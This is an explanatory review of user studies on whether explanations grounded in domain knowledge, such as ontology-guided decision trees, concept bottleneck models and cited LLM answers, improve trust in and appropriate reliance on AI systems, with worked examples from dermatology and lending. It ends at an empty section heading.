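# Do explanations grounded in domain knowledge improve user trust? The evidence from user studies

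## What it means to ground an explanation in domain knowledge

Explainable AI research tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Most modern systems are neural networks, which compute an answer from a very large set of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Grounding an explanation in domain knowledge means putting it in terms that a field already uses, such as a dermatologist's signs of melanoma or a bank's categories of borrower. Researchers hope that people will understand a system better, and trust it more, if they recognise the reasons given for its output. Whether the system deserves the extra trust is a separate question that is harder to test.

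A model might classify a photograph of a dark spot on someone's skin as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, rather than a nevus, an ordinary mole. The explanation a doctor gets might be a heat map, a list of recognised signs or a paragraph of prose.

A heat map colours the parts of the photograph that most influenced the model's output. If the colour sits on the lower left of the spot and the doctor finds a suspicious feature there, it is natural to assume that the model used that feature. But the map shows only the location, and the user has to infer the reason. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2023) calls this the interpretability gap. The same patch may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and the map doesn't show whether the model relied on that or on the medical feature.

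Their own system lists the melanoma criteria it detected and outlines the region where it detected each one. The list draws on ten criteria, including grey patterns, blood vessels of varied shapes, and black dots or globules at the edge of the lesion. A dermatologist can check whether there is a grey pattern inside the outline. It remains unclear how the network came to detect a "grey pattern", and whether it responds to the same thing that a dermatologist means by the words.

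Explanations written as a paragraph are the easiest to read. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, write them. These explanations could draw on the ABCD rule that doctors use for melanoma (asymmetry, irregular borders, multiple colours, a diameter greater than a pencil eraser's). But the researchers' own classifier had made the diagnosis, and they then asked GPT-4V to explain the result. The reader therefore gets a good account of why someone might call a spot melanoma, but no information about why the classifier did.

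### Ontologies and stand-in models

A domain concept is a category that practitioners of a field already use, such as "irregular pigment pattern" or "loan applicant". An ontology is a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate, for example which concept is a kind of which. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, give a small one for lending. One line of it states that a loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan:

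LoanApplicant ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan

Here ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and the last part picks out things that have applied for at least one loan. Other lines place Person under physical objects, Loan under abstract objects, and Female and Male under Gender. A program can use these lines to infer facts that nobody wrote down, such as that every loan applicant is a physical object, and to work out which concepts are more general than others.

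Not everything called an ontology is so formal. The people who made the dermatologists' list call it an ontology, but it is closer to a checklist sorted under two diagnoses. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) also point out in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* that people can formalise one domain in different ways and at different levels of detail. The domain knowledge behind an explanation is therefore always a particular group's version of what the field knows.

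A post-hoc explanation is one produced afterward for a model that was not built to be readable. The heat map and the GPT-4V paragraph are both post-hoc. Another common form is the surrogate model, a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of questions ending in an answer), that researchers train to imitate the complex one. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. If a tree and a network agree on 93 of 100 loan applications, fidelity is 93%, and on the other seven the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. Fidelity does not measure whether the decisions were good.

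Fidelity measures how often two models give the same answers, but they can do so for different reasons. A network might turn applicants down for low income while a decision tree built to imitate it does so for living in a poor district, and the two would seldom disagree. Researchers who treat fidelity as evidence about reasoning assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. This assumption is surely false in general. It may be close enough to true in particular cases, but researchers would have to show that it is.

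### Three ways of grounding

**Steering a surrogate towards ontology concepts.** Confalonieri and colleagues use an algorithm called Trepan Reloaded to build a decision tree from a neural network's answers, giving priority to questions about more general concepts in the ontology. The network does not change, so the tree is linked to the network's computation only by its fidelity, meaning how often the two give the same answer. Using the ontology lowered average fidelity slightly, from 92.73% to 92.63% for the loan trees and from 89.23% to 88.17% for the heart disease trees.

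The ontology changes what the tree contains. One small loan tree puts gender ahead of marital status because gender is the more abstract concept, and it leaves out credit history and education because the ontology had no concepts for them. If the network relied on credit history, a reader couldn't learn that from the tree. Several different trees can apparently imitate the same network about equally well, and the method uses the ontology to choose a readable one.

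**Computing the answer from domain concepts.** The melanoma system first predicts which signs are present and then calls the lesion melanoma if it has detected at least two melanoma signs, so changing enough of the listed signs changes the diagnosis. Concept bottleneck models generalise this idea. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) write the prediction as *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns an image *x* into concept scores and *f* is a simple formula that computes the answer from those scores. In their example, the model misses a bird's striped chest and names the wrong species. When a user marks the stripe as present, the model recomputes its answer and names the right one.

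This is the closest connection of the three, but it covers only the second step. The network *g*, which detects the striped chest, is as opaque as any other neural network. The concept scores can also contain information beyond the concepts they are labelled with, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses as information leakage. For example, a score of 0.62 instead of 0.64 for "striped chest" could, in principle, encode something about the background.

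In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied concept layers added to existing networks. They replaced the concepts with random, meaningless projections of the network's internal activity, and accuracy stayed competitive. Enough random projections preserve the distances between inputs, so the final classifier can in effect reconstruct the original activity, regardless of how the concepts are labelled. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the predictions depend on the named concepts. Real concept labels can also be wrong, for instance when an automatic labeller consistently marks "sky" and "clouds" together.

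The melanoma rule probably allows less leakage, since it counts detected signs and ignores fine differences in score. However, Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a model to use human categories may prevent it from detecting patterns that humans do not see.

**Attaching domain text or sources to an answer** gives the loosest tie between an explanation and the model's computation. When GPT-4V explains another model's diagnosis, the diagnosis is the only link between the explanation and that model's computation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and then writes an answer with links to them. Because retrieval comes first, the passages can shape the answer, but they don't necessarily do so. On the 192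 questions that three physicians each rated, the physicians judged 60.6% of the cited sources to support the answer. Even a supportive source shows only that the answer is defensible, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

### Alignment and faithfulness

An explanation is aligned if its content agrees with what experts in the field consider relevant. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) uses a dog detector to illustrate alignment. An explanation that highlights the dog is aligned and one that highlights the background is unaligned, regardless of which the detector used. The two properties vary independently, so an explanation can be aligned, faithful, both or neither.

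| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The list names grey patterns and black dots at the edge, and the model called melanoma because it detected those two signs. | A paragraph points to an irregular border, but the model responded to a purple pen mark beside the lesion. |
| **Unaligned** | The explanation names the purple pen mark, and the model did respond to it. | A heat map lights up bare skin in the corner, but the model responded to the lesion's border. |

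The pen mark is a realistic example. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin and found that the dots affected a model's classification. The dots had this effect on darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on lighter skin only when it didn't.

An explanation that cites the pen mark is useful because it looks bad. A dermatologist knows that ink is not a sign of cancer and will stop trusting that output. The explanation about the irregular border comes from the same faulty model but raises no alarm, which makes the aligned but unfaithful explanation the troublesome one. Users can judge alignment by reading an explanation because they know the field, but they cannot judge faithfulness this way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who already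 understood the model would not need the explanation. In their example, which they think may be the worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

An aligned explanation can also be wrong about the case. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but irregular mole that their classifier labelled melanoma. Given that label, GPT-4V matched the mole to real melanoma criteria with lines such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader without medical training has little chance of noticing that the conclusion is false.

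Unfaithful explanations aren't necessarily harmful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system works, yet users would make better decisions with them because they look worse exactly when the answer is wrong. Whether an explanation helps users therefore depends largely on whether it becomes less convincing when the model errs. Explanations from a language model instructed to justify whatever diagnosis it receives seem unlikely to become much less convincing when the diagnosis is wrong, although the model may then have fewer real signs to mention.

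Researchers also cannot directly observe which column of the table an explanation belongs in. They test faithfulness with indirect measures. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, whether that is following it, adjusting towards it or rejecting it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) treats trust as an attitude that favours the decision to rely, but a user can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift may follow a tool without much faith in it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research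 on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses this situation as "reliance without trust". Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong.

More trust is desirable only if the system deserves it, so researchers also discuss calibrated trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) takes the idea from John Lee and Katrina See, who defined calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness. An overall match is a weak requirement, however. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a user follows it 80% of the time, at random. The two rates match, but the user still accepts four out of five wrong answers. The stricter definition, which is the one that matters for explanations, requires trust to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong.

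*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A doctor who trusts an accurate model because its explanations read like a textbook has the right level of trust for the wrong reason, and would presumably keep trusting the model if it got worse. Studies do not always distinguish these ideas. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users go along with the AI.

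Four views of what grounded explanations do for users run through the research:

- Ontologies make explanations easier to understand, because people follow a model's logic more readily when it runs through general and familiar concepts.
- Professionals trust a system more when it gives its reasons in the terms of their profession.
- Familiar explanations persuade people whether or not they describe the model correctly.
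- Domain concepts help only when users can check them against the case in front of them and correct the ones the model got wrong.

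## How studies measure trust, reliance and understanding

The case for ontologies is mainly that they improve understanding, whereas the worry about persuasion concerns what people do when the model is wrong. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. A user can rate a system highly, ignore its advice and misjudge what it will do next in the same session.

### Asking people about their trust

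Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) presents a trust scale for explanation research that had already appeared in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements, including "I feel that it works well" and "I like using the system for decision making". One statement is negative (the user is wary of the tool), so researchers reverse its score before averaging all eight.

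Some of the statements are poorly suited to this purpose. One is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A user who strongly agrees with that about a model that is right 80% of the time overestimates it, so the highest score is not the best one. Another statement is about how quickly the tool works, which an explanation should not affect.

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* reports a test of the scale in which 1,485 people watched videos of good and bad chatbots and self-driving cars. The good chatbot scored 3.55 on average and the bad one 1.73, while the cars scored 3.14 and 1.65. Answers to the eight statements were also correlated strongly enough to justify averaging them into a single score. But the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The scale can evidently distinguish a working system from an absurd one, but this test doesn't show whether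 it would detect the much smaller difference between a right diagnosis and a wrong one with a good explanation attached.

The scale also gives no separate score for distrust. An older and more popular questionnaire, by Jian and colleagues, has 12 statements, five of them about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive." Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. In the video experiment, however, treating them as two separate factors fitted the answers better, with a correlation of about −0.7 between the two. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a similar correlation, −0.6. Apparently, people can be fairly confident in a tool and still somewhat suspicious of it. Some faithful explanations, such as the one that names the pen mark, ought to raise suspicion, and a scale that runs only from low to high trust may not detect it.

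The timing of the questions also matters. *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends giving the full scale to people who have used a system for a while, and repeating some or all of the questions during use, for instance after each explanation. Researchers could then compare trust after right answers with trust after wrong ones. A single rating at the end of a session covers all the cases at once, so it cannot measure calibration in the stricter sense.

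Some researchers ask instead whether the user would recommend the model to others. A recommendation carries a little more risk for the user than a rating does, since a colleague who follows it may later complain. It is also closer to a hospital's decision about whether to adopt the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests that how easily people can be persuaded to adopt a system may be the most direct test of it, but adds that many users will settle for a shallow explanation. A recommendation also covers the whole system, so it doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from accuracy, speed and convenience.

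Interviews can capture some of the detail that a score loses. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, had psychologists at a Danish online clinic think aloud while they used a model on synthetic patient records. The psychologists trusted the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and an average trust score would have hidden that condition. But because the records were synthetic, the interviews cannot establish what the same psychologists would do with real patients.

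### Watching what people do

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of a user's final decisions that match the model's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the user changed to the model's answer.

Agreement with an AI's advice is a poor measure of trust because people often reach the same answer without help, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor or wait. The participants then read advice from an AI model and chose again. Kopka and colleagues measured reliance only among the 146 people whose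 first choice differed from the AI's, because the other 239 (62%) had agreed with the advice before seeing it.

This solution has two drawbacks. It leaves only the participants who disagreed with the model, and they may know less than the others or have been given harder cases. Asking for a first answer may also change the second, because somebody who has committed to a diagnosis has thought about the case and may want to defend that answer. In ordinary use, the model's output might be on the screen from the start.

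When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the user moved. Psychologists who study advice use a set-up in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. Weight of advice expresses the judge's movement as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the model recommends 200, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight of advice is 50/100, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and 1 means the doctor adopted its dose exactly. The formula is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 198, sees a recommendation of 200 and ends at 206 gets a weight of 4. The formula also doesn't distinguish a move towards a good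 dose from a move towards a dangerous one.

Intensive-care researchers have used both kinds of design. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulation prescribed before and after seeing the model's suggestion, and changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) instead compared the doses of doctors who saw a suggestion with the doses that other doctors chose for the same patient without one. These doctors had no first answer to defend, but the method gives only a group average, so it cannot identify which doctors relied on the model.

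### Separating right answers from wrong ones

All of these measures can rise when users follow bad advice. In a hypothetical study, a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. One group of users sees the model's answers with explanations, and another sees them without.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
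| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 91% |
| Users' accuracy | 80% | 81% |
| Acceptance of right answers | 87.5% | 95% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 50% | 75% |

When a question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects the wrong one ends up with the right one. Users' accuracy is therefore the number of right answers they accepted plus the number of wrong answers they rejected, which is 70 + 10 = 80 without explanations and 76 + 5 = 81 with them.

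A paper on this experiment could truthfully report that explanations raised agreement by 11 points and accuracy slightly. But with the explanations, users accept three quarters of the model's mistakes instead of half. The gap between how often they accept right and wrong answers has shrunk from 37.5 points to 20, so they are worse at telling the two apart.

Accuracy hides this because the model is usually right. The explanations led users to accept six more right answers and five more wrong ones, for a net gain of one. If users kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right on only 60 cases, their accuracy would fall from 72.5% without explanations to 67% with them. The explanations would have no net effect on accuracy if the model were right about 77% of the time. Explanations that help users in a study could therefore make them less accurate at a hospital where the same model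 is right less often.

The agreement figures are also hard to interpret without knowing what users would have answered alone. If they would have given the model's answer in 72 of the 100 cases anyway, and never switched away from it, 80% agreement means that they switched to it in 8 of the other 28 cases (29%). At 91% agreement, they switched in 19 (68%). Even at 80% agreement, then, users would have kept their own answer in most of the cases where it differed from the model's.

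How often users agree with a model doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Rejecting correct advice is called underreliance, the opposite of overreliance. *Knowing About Knowing* measures appropriate reliance with two ratios. The first is how often users switch to the model's answer when they started out wrong and the model was right. The second is how often users keep their own answer when they started out right and the model was wrong. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A good explanation should raise both ratios, or raise one without lowering the other.

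*Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that definitions of overreliance vary across the literature and that the relative accuracy of the person and the machine matters. If a student is right 60% of the time alone, a model is right 80% of the time, and the student can't tell when the model is wrong, the student does best by always following it, even though this means accepting every mistake. Overreliance seems a somewhat harsh term for this. Studies of explanations should still count these accepted mistakes, because a large part of the purpose of explanations is to help people notice them.

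### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Kopka and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. Among the 146 people who first disagreed with the AI, scores on a new trust scale for health advice had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to the AI's answer (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49). For the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, the correlation was 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39). The new scale may well be better, but the intervals overlap a good deal. Squaring the correlations shows that trust was associated with only about 12% of the variation in switching on the new scale and 6% on the older one. These figures include switching to the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

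Nagendran and colleagues studied 86 doctors and found that the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the accompanying recommendations. The doctors also said they were fairly unlikely to use such a system, with averages of 2.55 out of 5 for those in training and 2.16 for consultants, yet the model's suggestions changed their doses. The researchers conclude that self-reports are doubtful evidence of how explanations affect experts.

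There are several plausible reasons for the mismatch. Doctors rate the system in general, but each decision is about one patient, on whom they already have a view. People also may not know what influenced them. And Kopka and colleagues argue that many questionnaires measure whether a system seems reliable or competent, not whether someone is willing to act on a particular piece of its advice. A higher rating is therefore weak evidence that people rely on a system more, and even weaker evidence that they rely on it better. Ratings still have some value, since how people feel about a system probably affects whether they agree to use it at all.

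### Measuring understanding and alignment

The most direct test of understanding is to show people a new case and ask them to predict the model's output. *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends scoring these predictions for correctness and speed on both typical and unusual cases. It also recommends asking people to explain the model's output on rare cases.

Asking users to predict a model's outputs tests their understanding best on the cases the model gets wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, an expert who solves every case correctly will predict 80% of its outputs without knowing how it works, but predicting its mistakes takes some knowledge of the model. When the questions are about a surrogate model, users can answer them by reading the surrogate. Correct answers then show that the surrogate is readable, and are evidence about the network only to the extent that the surrogate matches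 it.

Response time is ambiguous on its own, because a quick answer may mean that the explanation was clear or that the user skipped it. Quick and correct answers are better evidence of a clear explanation, provided that guessing would not have done nearly as well. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors took about 83 seconds per case with an explanation and 79 with the model's suggestion alone, and the differences between conditions were not significant. The doctors could have read the explanations and decided faster as a result, or they could have barely looked at them.

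Self-rated ease of understanding takes less work to collect but is easier to misread. *Metrics for Explainable AI* includes a satisfaction scale on which people rate whether they understand how the tool works and whether the explanation has enough detail. Even sincere ratings measure whether people feel they understand rather than what they have learned, and an unfaithful explanation can also produce that feeling.

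Alignment needs a measure of its own, and for lists of signs one option is the Sørensen-Dice overlap. It is twice the number of shared items divided by the total length of the two lists:

overlap = 2 × shared signs / (clinician's signs + system's signs)

If a clinician lists three signs of melanoma and the system's explanation contains two, one of which is also on the clinician's list, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. The same formula works for image regions if researchers count pixels instead of signs.

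A high overlap is evidence of alignment but not of faithfulness. The measure also gives every sign equal weight and penalizes the system for naming a sign that the clinician overlooked. Long lists can also score well. A system that named all ten melanoma criteria for every lesion would include all three of the clinician's signs and score 6/13, or about 0.46, which is higher than the 0.4 of the system that selected particular signs. Clinicians also differ among themselves, so the overlap between two clinicians is a fairer benchmark than a perfect score of 1.

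### The comparisons a study needs

To isolate the effect of domain knowledge, a study needs four groups. The first works without AI, and the second sees only the model's answer. The third sees the same answer with an explanation that isn't aligned with domain knowledge, and the fourth sees it with an explanation that is.

Comparing the answer-only group with the group that has no AI measures the effect of the advice itself. Without that comparison, researchers may credit explanations with a benefit that came from an accurate model. Comparing the unaligned explanation with the answer alone measures the effect of having any explanation, which may be considerable. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations moved people's answers further, whether the explanations were good or poor. Only the difference between the aligned and unaligned groups is evidence about the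 effect of domain knowledge, and the two explanations should have about the same length and the same format.

To measure overreliance, a study must show enough wrong answers to every group that sees the model's output. If each user gets 16 cases from a model that is right 80% of the time, only about three of those cases can reveal overreliance. Researchers can include extra errors, but users may then learn to distrust the model more than they would in practice.

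Studies tend to include some of these groups. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) includes treatment decisions made without AI, with a short text recommendation, and with an explanation of the features behind the recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues tested four conditions: no advice, other doctors' doses, the model's suggestion, and the suggestion plus an explanation. The explanation did not influence doctors any more than the suggestion alone. However, several doctors commented that the variables it listed did not seem physiologically plausible, so it may have been unaligned, at least in their view. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect an aligned explanation would have had.

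### What clinical studies have measured

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 86 compared people working with AI against people working without it. Fifty-seven explicitly measured trust. Among those, 41 used self-reports, 19 used interviews or similar evidence, and 17 used behaviour such as overriding the AI, with some studies using more than one kind.

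Only six studies used a calibration measure, which connects trust to whether the AI was correct. That is about a tenth of the studies that measured trust and 4% of the whole set. The number with relevant data may be somewhat higher, because a study can record how often doctors accept wrong advice without describing this as trust. But Strong and colleagues list 11 studies as finding well-calibrated trust, so some of those findings presumably rest on looser evidence, such as better overall accuracy. They say one cannot tell from the literature how far stated trust and observed reliance differ, or in which direction. They recommend that researchers collect trust ratings, behaviour and calibration measures together, and vary the AI's error rate.

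*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower set of 82 studies in which people evaluated AI explanations. Only four explicitly compared different explanation methods, so very few could have separated the effect of a particular kind of explanation from the effect of having any explanation. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer, which would leave at most four people in each of the four groups above if divided equally.

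## The case that ontologies make explanations easier to understand

In 2021, Confalonieri and colleagues ran the main experiment behind the view that ontologies make explanations easier to understand, comparing decision trees built with and without an ontology. They reasoned that people are more familiar with general concepts than with specialised ones, so an explanation that could use either should use the general ones. An ontology records which concepts are more general, so a program can choose them automatically.

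### How Trepan Reloaded builds a tree

Trepan Reloaded is a modified version of Trepan, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed to turn a trained neural network into a readable decision tree. Trepan works in four steps:

1. It runs examples, such as past loan applications, through the network and records the network's answers.
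2. It considers the available questions about an applicant (Is the income above €50,000? Is the applicant married?) and puts the one that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals at the top of the tree.
3. It moves to the branch with the most room for improvement and repeats the search there. Few real applications may fit the conditions of a low branch, so Trepan makes up more that do and has the network label them.
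4. It stops when nearly every branch contains only one answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

Confalonieri and colleagues also built trees directly from the data, without the network, using a standard algorithm called C4.5. By their measure, which counts leaves and branches, these trees were roughly twice as complex as Trepan's. They were also slightly less accurate.

Trepan picks its questions by information gain, which depends on entropy, a measure of how mixed the network's answers are within a group. Entropy is 0 if the network gave everyone in the group the same answer and 1 if it approved exactly half of them.

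information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after it

Suppose the network approved 100 of 200 applicants, so the entropy is 1. A question about marital status splits the applicants into two groups of 100, with 80 approvals in one and 20 in the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.72, so the gain is 0.28. A question about gender splits them into groups with 75 and 25 approvals, for a gain of 0.19. Trepan would therefore split on marital status first.

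Trepan Reloaded multiplies each gain by (1 − IC), where IC is the information content of the concept that the question is about:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of X's subconcepts) / log(number of all subconcepts)

The subconcepts of X are X itself, every concept below it in the ontology, and the "empty concept", a formal placeholder for a category with no members. General concepts have many subconcepts, so their IC is low and they keep most of their gain.

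Confalonieri and colleagues use a small loan ontology with 13 subconcepts in all as an illustration. LoanApplicant has two subconcepts, itself and the empty concept, so its IC is 1 − log 2 / log 13 = 0.73, and a question about it keeps 27% of its gain. Entity, the most general concept, has 12 subconcepts and an IC of 0.03 (the paper prints 0.04), so a question about it keeps 97%. By the same count, Gender has four subconcepts (itself, Male, Female and the empty concept), so a question about it keeps 54%.

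If marital status had no subconcepts in this ontology, it would keep 27% of its gain, as LoanApplicant does. Its gain would fall from 0.28 to about 0.08, while gender's would fall from 0.19 to 0.10, so Trepan Reloaded would test gender first. The preference for concepts with more subconcepts is fairly strong. A concept with four gets twice the weight of a concept with two, however large the ontology is, so marital status would come first only if it separated approvals from refusals more than twice as well as gender.

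The formula treats a concept as general if the ontology lists many things under it, but people may not find that concept general. Adding Married, Divorced and Widowed under marital status would give it five subconcepts and move it ahead of gender, even though neither the network nor the reader had changed. The order of the questions therefore depends partly on how much detail the ontology's writers included.

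### The 2021 experiment

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on heart disease data, and wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each. They then extracted small, medium and large decision trees from each network, with and without the ontology, making 12 trees in total. The small trees had at most 10 questions and the large ones had 21 to 30.

Sixty-three volunteers took part online, 34 with the loan trees and 29 with the heart disease trees. They watched a short video about decision trees and did not know which trees used an ontology. There were four tasks:

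- **Classification:** use the tree to find the outcome for a described person.
- **Inspection:** decide whether a statement about the tree is true, for instance that education affects the outcome for a male applicant.
- **Comparison:** rate which of two trees of the same size is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** say what somebody with an unfavourable outcome could do to change it, if anything.

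The average results for three of the tasks were as follows, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| | Confidence in the answer | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| | Ease of understanding | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
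| | Confidence in the answer | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Time | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

These improvements are large. The share of wrong answers roughly halved in the first two tasks, and people also answered faster, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from taking more time. A few very slow answers probably inflated the 43-second average for the standard trees, since the standard deviation was 65 seconds for those trees and 16 for the others. But the ontology still had a clear effect when the researchers analysed the logarithm of the time taken for correct answers, which gives extreme values less weight.

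The trees that used the ontology were also slightly less complex (averaging 2.63 against 2.89 for loans, and 3.46 against 3.56 for heart disease). That difference doesn't seem to explain the result, because the effect remained when the analysis took complexity into account.

The evidence is weaker in two places. When people compared trees side by side, they found the small and medium trees built with the ontology easier to understand, but for large trees the preference was clear only with the loan data. In the empowerment task, the improvement in correct answers was statistically significant only for loans, although people were faster with the ontology's trees on both kinds of data.

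The ontology lowered fidelity only slightly. Accuracy fell more, from 82.4% to 80.9% for loans and from 86.0% to 82.8% for heart disease, but this drop matters less because the trees are supposed to imitate the network, including its mistakes.

Participants answered questions about the trees, which matched the networks they were meant to explain only about 90% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that people would still have understood the network better with the ontology. If people's mistakes in reading a tree are unrelated to the tree's mistakes in matching the network, they would predict the network's answer about 80% of the time with the standard trees and about 86% with the ontology's trees. The 7-point gain in the classification task shrinks to about 5 points when measured against the network.

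### What the experiment leaves open

The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Of the 63, 28 had a PhD and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. A wish to please the researchers shouldn't have favoured either kind of tree, since participants didn't know which kind they were seeing. But a study of this group provides little evidence about how a typical loan applicant would cope with a tree of 25 questions, or whether a cardiologist would benefit from the ontology at all.

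Confalonieri and colleagues present explanations as a way to increase trust, but they did not measure trust in the network. The confidence ratings are about the participants' own answers. Someone can be sure of having read a tree correctly and also think that the bank should scrap the model. In fact, a clearer explanation could well reduce trust. The researchers suggest that their trees could expose discriminatory features such as gender, and a reader who sees gender near the top of a loan tree has good reason to object. (An explanation that hides such a feature would presumably have the opposite effect.)

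A bigger problem is that the two kinds of tree differ in content as well as vocabulary. Trepan Reloaded sets the gain of any feature missing from the ontology to zero, so such a feature can never appear in the tree. This is why credit history and education disappeared from the small loan tree.

The omission could have made the tasks easier. If participants have to say whether education affects a decision, and the tree doesn't include education, they can quickly answer no, which is correct for the tree but may be wrong for the network.

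The empowerment task matters most in practice, and it is also the task most affected by differences between the tree and the network. An answer counted as correct if the action would change the tree's decision, even if it would not change the network's. An applicant whom the network refused because of a poor credit record might give the "correct" answer, spend a year raising their income, and be refused again.

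The high fidelity of the loan trees is somewhat reassuring. Leaving out credit history and education barely reduced it on average, so either the network rarely depended on those features or other features could replace them. However, a replacement that reproduces the network's answers on existing applications may be useless as advice. For example, income might correlate with good credit in the data even if earning more doesn't repair anyone's credit record.

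It is therefore unclear why people did better with the ontology. They may have found general concepts easier, as the researchers believe, or they may have benefited from having fewer features to consider. Two more groups could have helped distinguish these explanations. One would have seen trees from standard Trepan, with the features the ontology didn't cover removed in advance. The other would have seen trees from Trepan Reloaded, with the IC values shuffled at random among the concepts. If either group had done as well as the people with the real ontology, the algorithm's preference for general concepts would not have been the reason for the improvement.

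Another weakness is that the study used only six pairs of trees, so one or two confusing standard trees could account for a good part of the difference. The statistical analysis adjusted for differences in participants' skill at the tasks and in the trees' complexity, but not for other differences between the trees. The very low p-values are therefore good evidence that people understood these particular trees better, but much weaker evidence that the result would hold for other trees.

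### Are general concepts easier?

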